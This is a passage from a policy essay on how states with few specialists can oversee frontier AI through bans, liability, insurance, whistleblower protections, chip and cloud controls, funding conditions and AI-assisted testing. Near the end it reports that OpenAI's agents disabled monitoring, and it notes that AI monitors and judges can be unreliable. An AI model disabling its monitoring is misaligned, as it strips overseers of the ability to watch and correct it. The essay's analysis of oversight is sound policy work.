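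Casar has since called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. Singer and colleagues use that term for AI that fully automates AI research, which could then advance very quickly. Programmers at AI companies already use models to write code, so an inspector would have to decide when the human contribution had become too small to count. A company could keep a few researchers to approve the model's suggestions and say that humans were still in charge. Employees would know better than any inspector whether those approvals were a formality, so the ban would depend heavily on whistleblowers.

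Koonin objects more broadly that a ban in one country doesn't stop development in another, and may only move the work to places with less scrutiny. This objection is strongest for a country that doesn't host a developer, since its ban on building superintelligence would restrain nobody. A ban on selling or using a dangerous system would at least apply to people within its borders.

A vague ban can also do harm, as Nigeria's cybercrime law has done to journalists. An official who can't test for a precursor trait could still accuse an unpopular company or university laboratory of building a system that has it.

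### Lawsuits when the damage exceeds the company's wealth

Private lawsuits seem well suited to weak states, because the victims notice the harm and pay for much of the investigation. A lawsuit also doesn't depend on an agency's funding or willingness to act, as the private case against Meta in Lagos showed. However, neither California's nor New York's frontier law lets private citizens sue when a developer breaches its safety duties. In *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributes the loss of liability and safety provisions from California's bill to industry lobbying.

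The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) explains when lawsuits work better than regulation. Liability works better when companies know more about the risks than officials do, because a company that expects to pay for harm will look for the cheapest way to avoid it. It also tends to cost less to run, because courts act only after harm has occurred. Regulation works better when the company couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause, or when victims are unlikely to sue successfully.

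AI developers know far more than officials, which favours liability over regulation, but the limit on what they can pay in damages favours regulation. Suppose a company worth $100 billion could spend $1 billion to halve the chance of a $2 trillion disaster, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The precaution would save society $10 billion on average. But the company can't lose more than the $100 billion it has, so the precaution would reduce its expected liability by only $500 million, and a company that cared only about money wouldn't spend $1 billion on that.

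This problem grows with the size of the disaster. A large developer could pay for $1 billion in damage, the threshold at which SB 53 treats property damage as catastrophic, so the threat of a lawsuit should still influence it. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, the company could pay for only a tiny part of the harm. Lawsuits therefore work reasonably well against ordinary damage but poorly against the catastrophes that frontier laws mostly address. Shavell favoured using liability and regulation together.

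In a low-capacity state, the second weakness can matter as much. Someone harmed by a scam may not know which model the criminals used, and the developer can blame the local company that adapted the model. Even someone with a good claim can face the same slow courts and difficulty collecting money that regulators do. A legislature could help by making the local company that offers the service liable first and letting it recover the money from the developer, which would give the local company a reason to demand safer models.

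### Insurance certificates at the port

Compulsory insurance can make more money available for victims and give a private insurer a reason to care about precautions before any accident. It can also require little of officials, as shipping law shows. Under the 1992 International Convention on Civil Liability for Oil Pollution Damage, a ship carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil in bulk must have insurance or another financial guarantee. Member states check for it when ships use their ports, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. An official at a small port doesn't have to understand how the tanker was built. The owner wants to unload the oil, so the port has leverage even if the owner lives on another continent.

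A state could likewise require a business to show a certificate of insurance before offering a powerful AI service to the public. The insurer would need the technical skill, and could charge more for a model with weak safeguards. But insurers set prices from records of past losses, and few exist for frontier models. Insurers would also limit how much they paid out. A requirement to insure against trillions of dollars in damage would amount to a ban, because nobody would sell the policy, while a low requirement would leave the problem Shavell identified unsolved for the largest risks. Officials would also have to check that the insurer was real and solvent, which financial regulators already know how to do.

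### Which employees can speak, and to whom

An employee who has seen the tests can tell a regulator about a danger that no outsider knew to look for. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and tell the employee who made the report each month what they have done about it. If an employee shows in court that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

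SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report a breach of the law but not those who report dangerous conduct that no law forbids. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for the narrow coverage. The law does harm if an engineer speaks up in the mistaken belief that it covers everyone.

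An authority needs little technical skill to open a whistleblower hotline, but more to recognise which reports are serious. It can ask the informant to explain the documents and hire an expert for the few cases that need one. For governments outside the United States, the larger obstacle is the lack of legal protection for informants. California's SB 53 protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but it would not protect someone in San Francisco who warned Kenya's government about a danger to Kenyans. Kenya could protect employees of local firms, but most people with inside knowledge of frontier models work elsewhere. The EU's anonymous channel may be the best substitute for now, if the AI Office shares what it learns with other governments.

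### Suppliers of chips and cloud computing

Google is an effective gatekeeper for loan apps because it can remove one after checking a single document. Developers of frontier models depend on suppliers of chips and data centres much as loan apps depend on Google. A cloud company knows who its customers are and how much computing power they rent, and it can cut them off without a trial. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models with potential for malicious cyber activity. The cloud companies would have done most of the checking and reporting, and officials would have needed to read a customer record and a number.

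The supplier knows how much computing a customer does but not necessarily what the computing is for. A customer can split a training run between several suppliers, rent through a shell company or buy chips through a third country. Some suppliers also compete with their customers. Google, for example, rents out computing power and develops its own frontier models, so it might gain from reporting a rival too eagerly or from overlooking its own projects.

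Few governments can use this lever. Caputo describes an American rule of January 2025 that sorted countries into three groups. Close allies could import advanced chips freely, adversaries effectively couldn't, and most countries faced limits unless buyers met demanding security conditions. The Trump administration abandoned the rule within months, but it showed that the United States holds this power. Kenya and Chile can ask American suppliers for help, but they would be negotiating over American priorities. They have more influence over data centres on their own soil, which need land, electricity and permits.

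Control over chips also comes too late once a developer has released a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, and many people can download the files before anyone objects.

### Money with conditions attached

A development bank, charity or ministry that pays for an AI system can withhold the final payment until the builder has met the contract's safety conditions. It doesn't need a court, because it still holds the money. The people managing the contract mainly have to know what it requires, and they can hire someone to check the technical parts. For a health ministry buying a diagnostic tool, withholding payment is probably the most practical form of control.

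The contract should also require publication so that the results don't stay secret, as they did after two of Eticas's audits. This costs almost nothing if the funder insists on it before the work starts.

Written conditions can fail even when the funder is experienced. In 2015 the World Bank cancelled its funding for a road project in Uganda after allegations that construction workers had sexually abused local girls. The Bank had rules to protect communities, but it didn't act firmly until residents complained, and cancelling the funding could not undo the harm. A funder of AI projects would also need a way for patients or welfare recipients to report problems, because its staff visit rarely and mostly meet the people running the project.

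Funders have little influence over frontier developers, which don't depend on their grants. Governments can gain some influence as customers, and Hacker and colleagues suggest that states build up enough demand to negotiate with developers. A group of African health ministries buying one service together could ask for test results in their own languages and notice of updates. The developer could still decline if the contract was too small, and a ministry that badly needed the service might sign without these terms.

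### Do states without developers need frontier skill?

Most of these mechanisms can work to some extent without frontier skill, which supports a strong objection to training specialists in every country. Only a government that hosts a developer, controls essential chips or has a large market can make a company change a frontier model. If Malawi hired ten skilled testers and they found a dangerous ability, Malawi would still have to ask Washington or Brussels to act. It might do better to spend the money on courts, consumer protection and hospitals.

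Koonin's work supports this view. He separates the development of frontier models, which he thinks no single country can restrain, from their use, which national authorities already regulate in hiring, lending and medicine. Hacker and colleagues use the term "deployer states" for countries whose businesses adapt and use models built elsewhere. Competitors may help officials supervise these businesses, since no firm wants to lose customers to one that ignores the rules. Deployer states can also have some influence over developers through international standards bodies, where each country's standards organisation usually has one vote.

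The objection holds for most countries and most of the work, but it depends on the developer's home government being able to control the model, which it can't do once the weights are openly released. If a company in Lagos downloads an open-weight model and removes its safeguards, neither the original developer nor its home government can switch the model off. Nigeria is then the only state with direct power over that company. Its officials need competent testers to find out what the altered model does, though the testers can start from evaluations of the original.

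Some harm also depends on where people use a model, as the weaker results for safeguards in Kiswahili showed. A chatbot's medical advice might be safe in Boston but dangerous in a district where the recommended drug is unavailable or malaria is common. A foreign institute could run the local tests if someone supplied the questions, but it may not know what to ask. The most useful experts here are often nurses, teachers and election officials, working with a few programmers.

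The objection depends on a host government looking after everybody else's interests, and this is its least convincing part. When the United States lifted its controls on Fable 5 without publishing any tests, other governments couldn't tell whether the danger had gone. A host state may also accept a risk because its companies earn the profits and much of the damage would happen abroad. Several evaluators with different interests would make such a judgement easier to challenge.

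A regional team could do the testing for many African or Latin American governments, much as the EU pools its specialists, so each country wouldn't need its own institute. Each government would still make its own decision, and would need a few people who could explain the results to ministers and notice when a foreign report didn't fit how AI is used locally. The objection therefore shows that not every country needs frontier skill, but several groups of countries still have good reasons to have it, including some that will never host a developer.

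Even a regional team would need access to models before release, which developers may refuse to give. It could start by testing open-weight models and services already on sale, which don't require developers' cooperation, and use the size of its members' combined market to bargain for more access.

### Technical help from AI models

A shortage of specialists may matter less if officials can use AI models for some of the work. Singer and colleagues point to recent advances in mathematics and coding, and to models that have found and exploited unknown software flaws. An agency could have a model attack a local bank's chatbot, compare a safety plan with last year's version, or search hundreds of pages of another model's reasoning. Nigerian investigators could now compare WhatsApp's policies for Nigeria and Europe in minutes. The cost of these tasks has fallen so much that older estimates of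 how many staff an agency needs for routine work are probably too high.

The model's mistakes are still a problem. For instance, the AI judge in the joint multilingual tests often accepted harmful answers. Newer models may do better, but an official has to know how often the model is wrong before using it to accuse someone. A small agency could check this by giving the model cases with known answers, including a few with deliberately hidden faults, and having people read a random sample of its other cases.

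According to Johnson's report on the Californian lawsuit, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has told Congress that many frontier developers already rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. OpenAI's own agents disabled monitoring, so a regulator that buys the same kind of monitor should be wary of assuming that it works.

A regulator that rents its expertise from a developer also depends on a company it may have to investigate. The developer could see what officials were asking about unless the contract and technical arrangements prevented it. It could also change the model during an inquiry, so officials could no longer repeat their results. Ordinary versions of the model may refuse to help with attacks, even for a legitimate test, so the regulator might have to ask for special access. Access can also end for reasons unrelated to the regulator. An agency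 outside the United States that had built its work around Fable 5 would have lost access overnight on 12 June 2026.

An open-weight model avoids several of these problems because an agency can keep a fixed copy on its own computers, where nobody else can see the questions. It may be less capable than the best closed models, and its developer still has interests of its own. For important findings, officials could run the same test with models from two competing companies and have a person examine every disagreement. The developer under investigation will have good models too, perhaps better than the ones it sells, and many engineers who know how to use them. A tribunal will want a witness who can explain why the agency trusted its result, so somebody on the staff has to understand the test well enough to answer questions without asking the model.
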